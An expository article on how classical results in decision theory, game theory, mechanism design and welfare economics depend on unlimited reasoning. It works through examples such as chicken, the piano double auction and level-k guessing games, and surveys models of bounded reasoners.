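# Game theory, mechanism design and welfare economics for agents with bounded reasoning

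## The classical theorems and the assumption of unlimited reasoning

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Game theory extends this to several agents whose results depend on one another's choices. In mechanism design, the designer starts from a result she wants, such as an efficient sale, and looks for rules under which self-interested participants will produce it. Welfare economics studies when markets and other institutions serve their participants well. Economists built all four fields around an idealised agent that knows what it wants and finds the best available way to get it, however long the calculation takes. People, firms and computer programs are bounded reasoners, meaning that their time, memory or depth of thought limits which consequences they can work out. Whether a classical theorem still holds for them depends on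 the theorem and the kind of bound.

### Facts and what they imply

Classical theory assumes that an agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it knows. Suppose a traveller has a complete rail timetable but doesn't know whether the 9.15 is running late. She can't work this out by thinking, and classical theory handles her uncertainty well by giving her probabilities. She may also not know the quickest route to a town four changes away, even though she could work it out from the timetable. Classical theory can't represent this uncertainty because it assumes she has already done the reasoning.

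Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, makes the point with a choice between $100 and a box. The person choosing knows that the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1 and holds $200 otherwise. If the digit is not 1, standard theory predicts that a rational person takes the box, because the rule implies that it holds $200. A real person might put the chance of an empty box at one in ten, and a cautious one would take the $100.

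The problem comes from how theorists represent uncertainty. They list the possible "states of the world", each a complete and consistent description of how things might be, and treat an option as a function that assigns a consequence to every state. A state in which the digit is 1 would contradict arithmetic, so they leave it out. The box then pays $200 in every remaining state, which makes it identical in the model to a gift of $200. According to Lipman, the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka stated the general dilemma in 1975: either the agent knows all the implications of its knowledge, or some of the states are logically impossible.

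*Modeling Bounded Rationality* (Rubinstein, 1998) lists four assumptions implicit in the economist's "rational man": he knows exactly which options he has, he can rank them all, he calculates without limit or error, and he makes the same choice whichever of two logically equivalent descriptions he hears. Unlimited calculation and indifference to wording are both forms of logical omniscience.

Researchers within the field doubted this agent early on. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon found "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform the required computations in choices of any complexity. He estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but in two test positions he needed to examine fewer than 100 of them. Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory its standard subjective form, conceded in 1967 that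 its postulates commit people to acting on all the implications of what they know. He wondered whether anyone could fix this and suspected that trying would lead to paradox. *Modeling Rational Players* (Binmore, 1988) examined what modeling players as computing machines involves.

### Expected utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences among gambles are orderly in four respects chooses as if she gave each outcome a number and maximised the average. The exact version is about lotteries, which yield each of several outcomes with a known probability. The four axioms are:

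- **Completeness:** for any lotteries L and M, the agent prefers L, prefers M, or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- **Independence:** the agent prefers L to M if and only if it prefers a mixture of L with any N to the same mixture of M with N.

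An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that L is at least as good as M exactly when the expected value of u under L is at least its expected value under M. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The proof constructs u by assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and getting the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The payoffs in game theory are utilities of this kind, which is why theorists may average them.

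### Equilibrium in games

A solution concept is a rule that says which behaviour to expect in a game. The most widely used is Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. Around 1950, John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many actions, has an equilibrium in mixed strategies (probability distributions over actions). In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy maximises her expected payoff given the strategies of the others. The proof maps each profile of mixed strategies, one for each player, to the set of best replies to it. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some profile belongs to its own set of best replies, and that profile is an equilibrium. An economist can therefore model almost any conflict as a finite game and know that it has at least one equilibrium.

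It is less clear why anyone should play an equilibrium. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) pointed out that one player has reason to play her part only if she believes the other will play his, and he has reason to play his only if he believes she will play hers. Aumann remarked that this will look to many people like a plain circular argument. He proposed a more general solution concept, which the game of chicken illustrates. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or dare. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

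| | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other yields. In the third, each driver yields with probability 2/3, which leaves the other indifferent because yielding brings an expected payoff of 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3 and daring brings 7 × 2/3 = 14/3. In this third equilibrium, the drivers crash one time in nine.

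Suppose a mediator picks one of the three cells other than the crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver only her own part. A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other heard "yield", so she gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. If she hears "yield", the other driver is equally likely to have heard either word, so she gets (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average by obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by daring. Neither driver gains by disobeying if the other obeys, and each expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, more than the 14/3 of the mixed equilibrium. No lottery over the Nash equilibria can give both drivers 5, because the two drivers' payoffs sum to at most 28/3 in any Nash equilibrium.

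Such a distribution is a correlated equilibrium. In a two-player game, let p(j,k) be the probability that the mediator recommends action j to player 1 and k to player 2, and let h(j,k) be player 1's payoff. Player 1 is content to obey if, for every recommendation j and every alternative q,

Σₖ p(j,k) · [h(j,k) − h(q,k)] ≥ 0,

and the matching inequalities must hold for player 2. Every Nash equilibrium passes this test, so correlated equilibria exist in every finite game.

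The mediator is dispensable. Aumann supposed that the players start from the same prior probabilities, receive different information, and each choose an action that maximises expected payoff given that information. It is common knowledge that they do so: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Then, Aumann proved, the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium can arise in this way. The theorem matters because it derives equilibrium from individual rationality, without supposing that players know one another's strategies. (Players can also reach correlated equilibria by learning, over many rounds.)

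### Mechanisms and private information

*Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), a popular introduction to that year's economics prize, gives the example of Erika, who owns a piano that Peter might buy. The piano is worth x to her and y to him. Suppose both values lie between $0 and $1,000, with every amount equally likely. Each person knows only their own value, which is called their private information, or "type". A sale creates a gain of y − x, so it should happen whenever y is greater than x.

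A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the participants' messages into an outcome and payments. For example, an outsider could fix a price of $500 in advance, with a sale if both agree. Erika then does best to accept exactly when x is below $500, whatever Peter does. A strategy that is best whatever the others do is called a dominant strategy. A mechanism is incentive compatible if reporting one's true information is a best response. The fixed price meets the strongest version of this condition, because honesty is a dominant strategy. The drawback is that some trades are lost. If the piano is worth $600 to Erika and $900 to Peter, she keeps it.

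In a double auction both name a price, and if Peter's is at least as high as Erika's they trade at the midpoint. If both named their true values, they would make every worthwhile trade, but Erika does better to ask for a little more than x. She loses only sales at a price barely above x, which were worth almost nothing to her, and she is paid more in all the others. Peter has the same reason to bid low. In one equilibrium Erika asks 2x/3 + $250 and Peter bids 2y/3 + $83.33, so they trade only if y exceeds x by at least $250. A seller or buyer whose value rules out a sale names that value instead. If the piano is worth $400 to Erika and $600 to Peter, she asks $517, he bids $483, and they miss a gain of $200.

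Now suppose a broker asks Erika and Peter for their true values and then submits the equilibrium bids for the values they report. Erika could gain by reporting $450 when her true value is $400 only if she could have gained in the auction by asking what a $450 seller asks, and in equilibrium she could not. Honesty is therefore her best response on average, given her beliefs about Peter's value and assuming he is honest too. Economists call such a mechanism Bayesian incentive compatible. This property is weaker than honesty being a dominant strategy, because it depends on what Peter does.

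In a direct mechanism, participants simply report their types. The revelation principle states that whatever a mechanism achieves in equilibrium, a truthful direct mechanism can achieve too. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) proves this by building the direct mechanism from the original one. If type t sends the message m(t) in the original equilibrium, the new mechanism treats a report of t as the message m(t). Anyone who gained by reporting another type t′ would have gained by sending m(t′) in the original, which equilibrium rules out. A designer can therefore search among truthful direct mechanisms alone, and what is impossible for them is impossible for all mechanisms. However, the principle can fail when working out a message takes effort.

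### What no mechanism can do

A social choice function picks one outcome for each profile of private information. In an election, this means one winner for each combination of the voters' rankings. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 showed that if at least three candidates can win, and honest ranking is a dominant strategy for every voter (the best choice whatever the others do), then the function is a dictatorship. This means that the same voter's favourite among those candidates always wins.

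Seven voters choose among A, B and C by simple plurality, with ties going to the candidate first in the alphabet. Three voters rank A first, three rank B first, and the seventh ranks C first, then B, then A. If everyone votes honestly, A wins on the tie-break. If the seventh voter votes for B instead, B wins, which that voter prefers. The theorem rules out removing this incentive to vote dishonestly by redesigning the ballot.

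Payments offer a way around it. In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves designed mechanisms in which honesty is a dominant strategy and the group carries out a project, such as building a bridge, exactly when its total value exceeds its cost. According to the Academy, their main drawback is that the sums collected do not generally match the cost of the project.

Roger Myerson and Satterthwaite found in 1983 that even Bayesian incentive compatibility is too much to ask of Erika and Peter: no rules for bargaining can ensure that two people with private values always trade when they should. Let the two values be independent, with positive density over ranges that overlap. Then no mechanism has an equilibrium in which

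- the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more,
- every type of buyer and seller expects to lose nothing by taking part, and
- no outsider puts in money.

In the piano example, the average gain from perfect trade would be about $167. The double auction yields about $141 in the equilibrium above, and the fixed price of $500 yields $125. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that $141 is the most any mechanism can deliver here. The Academy points out that, because of this result, a government that sells a radio licence to the wrong firm cannot count on resale to correct the mistake.

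Revenue equivalence means that many auctions with different rules bring the seller the same amount on average. The theorem assumes that bidders are risk neutral (they care only about average gains) and that their values are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Any two auctions then have the same expected revenue if, in equilibrium, the bidder with the highest value always wins and a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to gain nothing. William Vickrey noticed the pattern in familiar auctions in 1961, and Myerson proved a general theorem in 1981.

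Consider, for instance, two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 100. If the winner pays the loser's bid, honest bidding is dominant, and average revenue is the expected lower value, 33.3. If the winner pays her own bid, each bidder offers half her value, and average revenue is half the expected higher value, also 33.3. By the theorem, a seller who wants more revenue has to change who wins, not merely how the winner pays. The revenue-maximizing minimum price in this example is 50, however many bidders there are. With two bidders, it raises average revenue to 41.7 but leaves the object unsold a quarter of the time.

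### Markets

The first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put in its modern form in the early 1950s, gives conditions under which every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. An allocation is Pareto efficient if no feasible alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone takes prices as given, each consumer buys the best bundle she can afford, each firm maximises profit, and supply equals demand. The conditions are that every good people care about has a market, nobody's consumption or production directly affects anyone else, and some small change in her bundle could always make each consumer happier. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* calls such conditions "very stringent (unrealistic)", but the theorem remains the standard case for leaving allocation to prices, and economists classify market failures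 by which condition fails.

For simplicity, this proof leaves out firms and lets consumers trade what they already own. Suppose that some other allocation made one person better off and nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices, the person who gains could not have afforded her new bundle, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as what they own, or they could have afforded something slightly better than what they chose. Together, the new bundles cost more than everything the consumers own, so there are not enough goods to supply those bundles.

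## Finding the step where a theorem relies on unlimited reasoning

The proof of the first welfare theorem requires consumers to work something out at only one point, when they choose the best bundle they can afford. In a shop with thousands of products, a consumer may never notice that bundle, and the proof then fails. A reader can look for such a step in any theorem by writing down exactly what the theorem states, separating that from how people use it, and then marking every point at which someone has to work something out.

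### The statement and its uses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) distinguishes reading a solution concept as advice about what players should do from reading it as a prediction of what they will do. Advice is useless to a player whose limited reasoning keeps her from working out what it recommends in her case, but a prediction can still come true if something other than reasoning, such as experience, leads people to the predicted behaviour.

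Limits on players' reasoning can't make Nash's existence theorem false. The theorem states that for any finite table of payoffs, some profile of mixed strategies satisfies a list of inequalities. It doesn't predict what players will do or advise them on what to do. The proof mentions best replies, but a best reply here is the maximum of a function, and nobody has to find it. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that derives Brouwer's fixed-point theorem from a combinatorial result and then applies it to games.

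Nash described two uses for the theorem in his doctoral thesis, and only one assumes that players are very powerful reasoners. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) quotes the thesis at length. In the "rationalistic" use, people play the game once. They know its full structure, deduce the one rational prediction of how everyone will play, and find no reason to depart from it. In the "mass action" use, large populations play the game repeatedly and notice which strategies do well. Nash wrote that these participants need not have "the ability and inclination to go through any complex reasoning processes".

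The mass-action use has its own requirements. At the same seminar, the economist Jörgen Weibull considered a population in which people only copy strategies already in use, and above-average strategies tend to spread. If the population settles with every strategy still in use, it is at a Nash equilibrium. It may settle elsewhere if a good strategy has died out, because nobody can copy it.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't assume that voters reason, either. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived it from a result about "game forms", which are functions that take one strategy from each player and return an outcome, with no utilities attached. If at least three outcomes are possible and every player has a dominant strategy whatever her preferences, then one player can dictate the outcome. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, points out that a game form doesn't specify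 which strategy is honest. The theorist has to add a rule that matches each ranking of the candidates to an honest ballot. Even with that rule, calling a voting rule manipulable means only that a voter could sometimes gain by misreporting her preferences. Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons why a real voter might not misreport. Predicting dishonest voting from the theorem therefore requires a further assumption, that some voter will find the profitable ballot and be willing to cast it.

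Expected utility theory is different because the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms describe the agent herself. Someone who prefers L to M under one description of the two lotteries and M to L under another already violates the axioms, so the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to her.

### Where someone has to think

Once the statement stands apart from its uses, the audit looks for six demands. A proof or an application may make several of them.

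1. The agent ranks her options consistently. Lipman's box, whose contents depend on a digit of √2, defeats anyone who can't calculate the digit.
2. She computes a best response. In the double auction, Erika must find the asking price that maximises her average gain, given how Peter bids.
3. She recognises a dominant strategy when she has one.
4. She predicts correctly what the others will do.
5. She trusts that the others reason as she does.
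6. The designer computes the rules, or the outcome that the rules prescribe.

To recognise a dominant strategy, an agent needn't predict what others will do, but she has to see that her strategy is best in every case. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014) points out that participants will report honestly only if they believe that honesty is in their interest. Checking this from a mechanism's specification is typically extremely hard and can be undecidable, meaning that no program could settle the question for every mechanism. With a fixed price the check is trivial, because nothing Erika says can change the price. The economist Shengwu Li defined "obviously strategy-proof" mechanisms to capture this kind of simplicity. According to *Obvious Strategyproofness Needs Monitoring for Good Approximations* (2017), Li also characterised them as the mechanisms that suit agents who have trouble reasoning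 case by case.

A theorem may rely on unlimited reasoning by the designer, which is easy to overlook. To decide whether to build a single bridge, the designer of a Clarke-Groves mechanism only has to add up reported values. But if she is dividing twenty different objects among ten bidders, she has to find the best of 10²⁰ possible allocations. The usual proof that honesty is a dominant strategy assumes that she finds it, so a designer who settles for a fairly good allocation may give bidders a reason to lie.

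### What players must know to be in equilibrium

Demands 4 and 5 are harder to identify. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) showed that Nash equilibrium requires much less than common knowledge of the game, of the players' rationality or of their strategies. Many theorists had written that such common knowledge was necessary.

Their conditions use mutual knowledge, a weaker notion which means only that everyone knows the fact. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows. If one student announces it aloud, it becomes common knowledge.

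Aumann and Brandenburger first observe that if each player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others will do, then their actions form a Nash equilibrium. Nobody needs to know that anyone else is rational. Suppose Rowena and Colin each choose C or D. They get 2 each if both choose C, 1 each if both choose D, and nothing otherwise. If each is rational and certain that the other will choose D, both choose D, which is an equilibrium. In Aumann and Brandenburger's example, this happens even though Rowena thinks there is a 50% chance that Colin is irrational. She is sure he will choose D, but she thinks there is a 50% chance that he will do so while believing she is equally likely to choose C or D. Choosing D with that belief would be irrational, because C would bring him 1 on average and D only 1/2.

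Players often don't know what the others will do, so the main theorems concern conjectures, the probabilities that each player assigns to the others' actions. A mixed strategy for Rowena now represents Colin's uncertainty about what she will do, so she need not toss a coin. In a two-player game, if each player knows both payoff functions, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's conjecture, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

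The proof is short. If Colin gives positive probability to Rowena's action a, then a must be a best reply to her conjecture about him, because he knows her payoffs, her conjecture and that she is rational. The same argument applies to any action of Colin's to which Rowena gives positive probability. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best replies to the other, so the two conjectures form an equilibrium.

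The inference that a must be a best reply relies on unlimited reasoning. To "know" something here means to give it probability 1. In the formal proof, there must be a state in which Rowena has these payoffs and this conjecture, is rational, and chooses a. Every state is logically consistent, so a is optimal there. A bounded Colin could be certain of her payoffs, her conjecture and her rationality, and still give some probability to an action that isn't her best reply, because he hasn't worked out which action is. The person facing Lipman's box has the same difficulty.

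With three or more players, the theorem also requires that the players start from the same probabilities (a common prior), as in Aumann's theorem on correlated equilibrium, and that their conjectures be common knowledge. Mutual knowledge is still enough for payoffs and rationality. One of the paper's examples shows why agreement about each player separately is not enough. Rowena, Colin and Matt all regard each other player's choice as a fair coin toss, and this is common knowledge. But when Rowena chooses "up", she believes that Colin's and Matt's choices always match, and "up" gives her a payoff of 1 exactly when they do. Against two independent coin tosses, its expected payoff would be only 1/2, and her other action would be better. All three players are rational, but the coin tosses are not an equilibrium.

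It isn't obvious how anyone could know another person's conjecture. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her, though they don't want to make too much of the story. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also end up in equilibrium by accident.

Later work has tested weaker conditions. *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium (2023)* lists three papers that reach the same results under somewhat weaker common-knowledge assumptions. Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, drops the common prior and assumes instead that players' beliefs are correct. In some games, mutual knowledge of rationality then contradicts mutual knowledge that beliefs are correct, but the two are always consistent in two-player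 zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

For those games, Brandl and Brandt (2026) drop the assumption that players know their opponent is rational in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*. They suppose that certain actions are plausible in each game. The plausible actions must all be best responses to a common belief about the opponent, and they must remain plausible when the players discard implausible ones. In almost all two-player zero-sum games, these two conditions lead to the unique equilibrium. This weakens demand 5, but demand 2 remains because the players still have to respond optimally.

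### Four assumptions inside one

Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, divides the equilibrium assumption in another way, which suits mechanism design. When Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that traders will play an equilibrium, they assume four things at once:

- Decision-theoretic rationality: Erika and Peter each do the best they can, given what they believe.
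- Homogeneous thinking: they reason about the game in the same way.
- Predictable beliefs: the designer can foresee what each of them will believe.
- Correct beliefs: what each expects of the other matches what the other does.

According to Crawford, experiments cast more doubt on homogeneous thinking and correct beliefs than on the other two. People playing a game for the first time seldom look for a fixed point or repeatedly eliminate dominated strategies. Many behave as a level-k model predicts. In this model, level 0 acts at random and each higher level best responds to the level just below. Most of these people appear to be at level 1 or 2.

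Level-k players calculate a best response correctly, but they base it on too simple a picture of the other player. A level-k model keeps the assumption of rationality and relaxes the other three in a specific way, whereas dropping all four would leave almost nothing to analyse. Beliefs stay predictable if the designer can observe each trader's level. Crawford separates the assumptions to find out which Myerson-Satterthwaite results depend on which assumption.

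### The audit of the classical theorems

The table applies the procedure to the theorems of the previous section. Where a theorem itself requires no reasoning by the agents, the entry refers to its use as a prediction.

| Theorem | Step that needs unlimited reasoning | Limit that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The agent ranks all lotteries consistently, however complicated their descriptions. | She can't work out what a lottery pays, and ranks two descriptions of it differently. |
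| Existence of Nash equilibrium | None in the theorem. As a prediction for a single play, players find best replies and predict one another correctly. | Best replies take too long to find, or players misjudge one another. |
| Aumann's theorem on correlated equilibrium | Every player maximises her expected payoff in every state, starting from a shared prior. | She draws the wrong conclusion from her information about the others' actions. |
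| Gibbard-Satterthwaite | None in the theorem. As a prediction of dishonest voting, a voter finds a ballot that serves her better than the honest one. | The search for that ballot takes too long. |
| Revelation principle | Participants find their equilibrium messages at no cost, in the original mechanism and in the direct one. | Working out a message takes effort, or a change of mechanism changes what participants expect of one another. |
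| Myerson-Satterthwaite | Traders play an equilibrium, with correct beliefs about each other's strategies. | Traders have too simple a picture of each other. |
| Revenue equivalence | Bidders play an equilibrium in each auction. | Bidders make different mistakes under different rules. |
| First welfare theorem | Each consumer finds the best bundle she can afford. | There are too many bundles to compare. |

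A theorem's conclusion may still be true when a step in its proof fails. Rubbini (2023), in *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations*, splits a solution concept into a theory of what agents expect and a theory of how they respond. For a broad class of solution concepts in which expectations may be wrong, the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem and revenue equivalence still hold, provided that every solution of the mechanism gives the same outcome. Crawford cites work in which revenue equivalence fails for level-k bidders. The two findings are compatible because a first-price auction doesn't meet Rubbini's condition when bidders at different levels bid differently.

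The effect of a broken step also depends on the kind of theorem. A broken step in the first welfare theorem removes a reason to trust markets, while one in an impossibility theorem may mean that a designer can achieve what the theorem seemed to rule out.

### Two common errors

A theorem can fail for an agent because she lacks facts, though people sometimes blame the assumption of logical omniscience. In the double auction, Erika's best asking price depends on how likely Peter is to have each possible value. If she has no idea what range his values cover, a faster computer won't help her. We can tell the two problems apart by imagining that the agent has unlimited time but no new facts. If she still fails, the theorem relied on what she knew and not on how well she could reason.

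The economist Robert Wilson made the corresponding complaint about game theory in 1987. He thought it was good at analysing trading rules that really are common knowledge, but deficient where it assumes that other things are common knowledge too, such as one trader's beliefs about another's preferences. He expected progress to come from repeatedly weakening such assumptions. Economists now speak of the Wilson doctrine, usually meaning that a mechanism should not depend on details its designer or participants are unlikely to know. A fixed price of $500 satisfies the doctrine for the traders, since each needs to know only their own value.

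Theorists can also overestimate how much common knowledge a result needs. Aumann wrote in 1987 that the assumption of common knowledge underlies all of game theory. He and Brandenburger withdrew the claim in 1995 because their theorems require only mutual knowledge of the payoffs.

The other error is to limit the agents' reasoning but still choose their equilibrium for them. The double auction has many equilibria. Suppose that Erika asks $900 whenever the piano is worth less than that to her and $1,000 otherwise, while Peter bids $900 whenever it is worth more than that to him and $0 otherwise. Neither can gain by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium, but the average gain from trade is $45, compared with $141 in the equilibrium that economists usually study. An analyst who lets both traders miss their best offers by a few dollars around the $141 equilibrium, and concludes that the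 auction tolerates bounded reasoning, is still assuming that both traders know which equilibrium to play. If they played the $900 equilibrium instead, the average gain would fall by $96.

Crawford notes that the revelation principle also assumes that someone can select which equilibrium the participants play. Nash faced this problem in his bargaining model, where two people state their demands simultaneously and get them only if the demands are compatible. Every efficient division is an equilibrium. He smoothed the boundary between compatible and incompatible demands and showed that only one division survives as the smoothing approaches zero. To coordinate using this argument, players would have to work through it themselves, which is harder than computing a best reply. An analyst can avoid the problem by requiring a good outcome in every equilibrium, or by modelling how the players reach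 an equilibrium.

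## Choosing a model of the bounded reasoner

To predict what bounded players will do, an analyst needs a definite model to replace the ideal agent. Researchers have mostly used four: a program whose payoff falls as it uses more computation, a player who thinks a fixed number of steps ahead, a learner who does well in hindsight, and a learner that no efficient method of a given kind can beat for long. Each drops a different part of the classical assumption, so a theorem that holds for one can fail for another.

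### Programs that pay for their computation

In a machine game, each player chooses a program and, other things equal, prefers one that uses less computation. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied two players who play the game infinitely many times. In each round, both get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. A player's program is a finite automaton, which has a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule that assigns an action to each state, and a rule that picks the next state from the current one and the opponent's last move. Players care first about their average payoff, and between two automata with the same average, they prefer the one with fewer states.

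Tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move, needs two states. If both players use it, they each get 2 per round and never enter the state for defection. Either player could switch to a one-state automaton that always cooperates and still get 2, so the pair is not an equilibrium. But if one player always cooperates, the other gains by defecting. Rubinstein proved that constant cooperation can't be a solution of this game, where a solution is an equilibrium in which neither player wants to change automata partway through.

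*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) gives a general definition of a game between bounded reasoners. Player i chooses a Turing machine Mᵢ, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, which takes her private information tᵢ as input and outputs her action aᵢ. A complexity function assigns a complexity cᵢ, such as running time or memory use, to each machine and input. Her utility uᵢ(t, a, c) depends on everyone's information, actions and complexities. The machines form a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise her expected utility by switching to another machine.

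In one of their examples, a player sees a random odd number between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹ and can declare it prime, declare it composite, or decline to answer. She gets 2 for a correct answer, −1000 for a wrong one, and 1 for declining. Running any primality test reduces her payoff by 2, so a correct answer found that way leaves her with 0. About one such number in 35 is prime, so always answering "composite" loses about 27 on average. Her best program therefore declines every time, whereas classical theory predicts that she answers correctly.

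Halpern and Pass also reach the opposite conclusion about tit for tat, showing that it can be an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. The payoffs are now 3 each for mutual cooperation, −3 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector, whose opponent gets −5. The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 but requires counting the rounds. With 20 rounds and payoffs that shrink by a tenth each round, the gain is worth 2 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.24. If using memory lowers a player's payoff by 0.25, counting isn't worthwhile, and tit for tat is an equilibrium. Tit for tat incurs no memory penalty in this model because the game shows each player the opponent's last move, whereas Rubinstein's model penalizes the strategy's second state.

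The results of a machine game also depend on how it limits memory, and some machine games have no equilibrium at all. Hernández and Solan (2014) proved in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* that if memory has a real cost and players can randomise over automata, equilibria can again produce every feasible payoff that gives each player at least what she could secure alone. An analyst can also cap the size of the automaton instead of giving memory a cost. According to Halpern's *Computer Science and Game Theory* (2008), Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that moderate caps allow almost full cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma of n rounds. If both automata can have 2ⁿ⁻¹ states or more, they defect throughout. Anyone who uses a machine game therefore has to defend the particular cost or cap.

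### Players who think a few steps ahead

To use the level-k model, the analyst first fixes a⁽⁰⁾, what level 0 does, usually as a random choice. Best responses (BR) then give the action of every higher level:

a⁽ᵏ⁾ = BR(a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) for k ≥ 1.

Suppose the members of a large group each name a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Random choices average 50, so a level-1 player names 33.3, a level-2 player names 22.2 and a level-3 player names 14.8. In the only equilibrium, everyone names 0.

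In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed in 2004, a level-k player instead best responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. Levels in the population follow a Poisson distribution, f(h) = e^(−τ)τʰ/h!, where f(h) is the share of players at level h and τ is the average level. A level-k player believes that the others are at levels 0 to k − 1 in the proportions f(0), …, f(k − 1), rescaled to add up to 1. If τ is 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She predicts an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and names two thirds of that, 26.7.

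A level-k player can have mistaken beliefs about the other players and still play as equilibrium predicts. Crawford points out that this happens in two-person games that players can solve with k rounds of deleting dominated strategies.

### Learners who do well in hindsight

A no-regret learner needs no theory of the other players. After T rounds in which she played a₁, …, a_T and the others played b₁, …, b_T, her regret is

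R_T = maxₐ Σₜ u(a, bₜ) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ),

the amount she would have gained by playing the best single action throughout. She is a no-regret learner if R_T/T falls to zero or below as T grows, whatever the others do.

In the game of chicken from the first section, suppose Column yields in five of ten rounds and dares in the other five, and Row makes the same choice as Column in every round. Row gets 5 × 6 + 5 × 0 = 30. Always yielding would have earned her 5 × 6 + 5 × 2 = 40 and always daring 35, so her regret is 10, or 1 per round.

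Simple rules keep regret low. Under one such rule, the learner plays each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the total payoff it would have earned so far. With n actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, a well-tuned version keeps expected regret per round below √(ln n / (2T)) over T rounds. For two actions and 1,000 rounds, the bound is less than 0.02. The learner must see the payoff each action would have earned, but she needn't know the others' payoffs or even that she is in a game.

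Regret is calculated with the other players' moves held fixed, which is a serious limitation when those players react. If two players cooperate through ten rounds of Halpern and Pass's prisoner's dilemma, each gets 30 before discounting. Either would have earned 50 by defecting every round against the same moves, so each has a regret of 20, although a tit-for-tat opponent would have retaliated after the first defection. No-regret learners therefore can't sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate.

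The same approach extends to agents who are unsure about mathematics or about their own options. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit it without limit. A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) doesn't overestimate its rewards and keeps testing every efficient hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than the agent expects.

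| Model | What it keeps | What it drops | Questions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine game | The best choice of program, and correct beliefs about the other programs | Free computation | Is a strategy worth what it costs to run? |
| Level-k and cognitive hierarchy | Exact best responses | Correct beliefs about other players | What will people do the first time they meet a game? |
| No-regret learner | Good average payoffs in the long run | Knowledge of the game, and good play in any one round | Where does repeated play lead on average? |
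| Learner judged against efficient hypotheses | Long-run success against every hypothesis in the class | Logical omniscience | What should an agent believe or do before it can finish a calculation? |

### Deciding how much to think

A machine game subtracts from a player's payoff for running a program but not for finding the best one, which may be harder. If the analyst also subtracts for the search, the player must then decide how to search, which also takes thought. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) observes that people do stop deliberating at some point in daily life, and the difficulty is to explain what makes stopping rational.

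Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) gives an earlier version of the choice between $100 and a box, in which the unknown sum depends on whether a certain 500-digit number is prime. The agent can choose right away, test the number first, or buy a book on algorithms to help her decide how to test it. Each new option brings new uncertainty, such as how long the test will take, and new ways to resolve that uncertainty.

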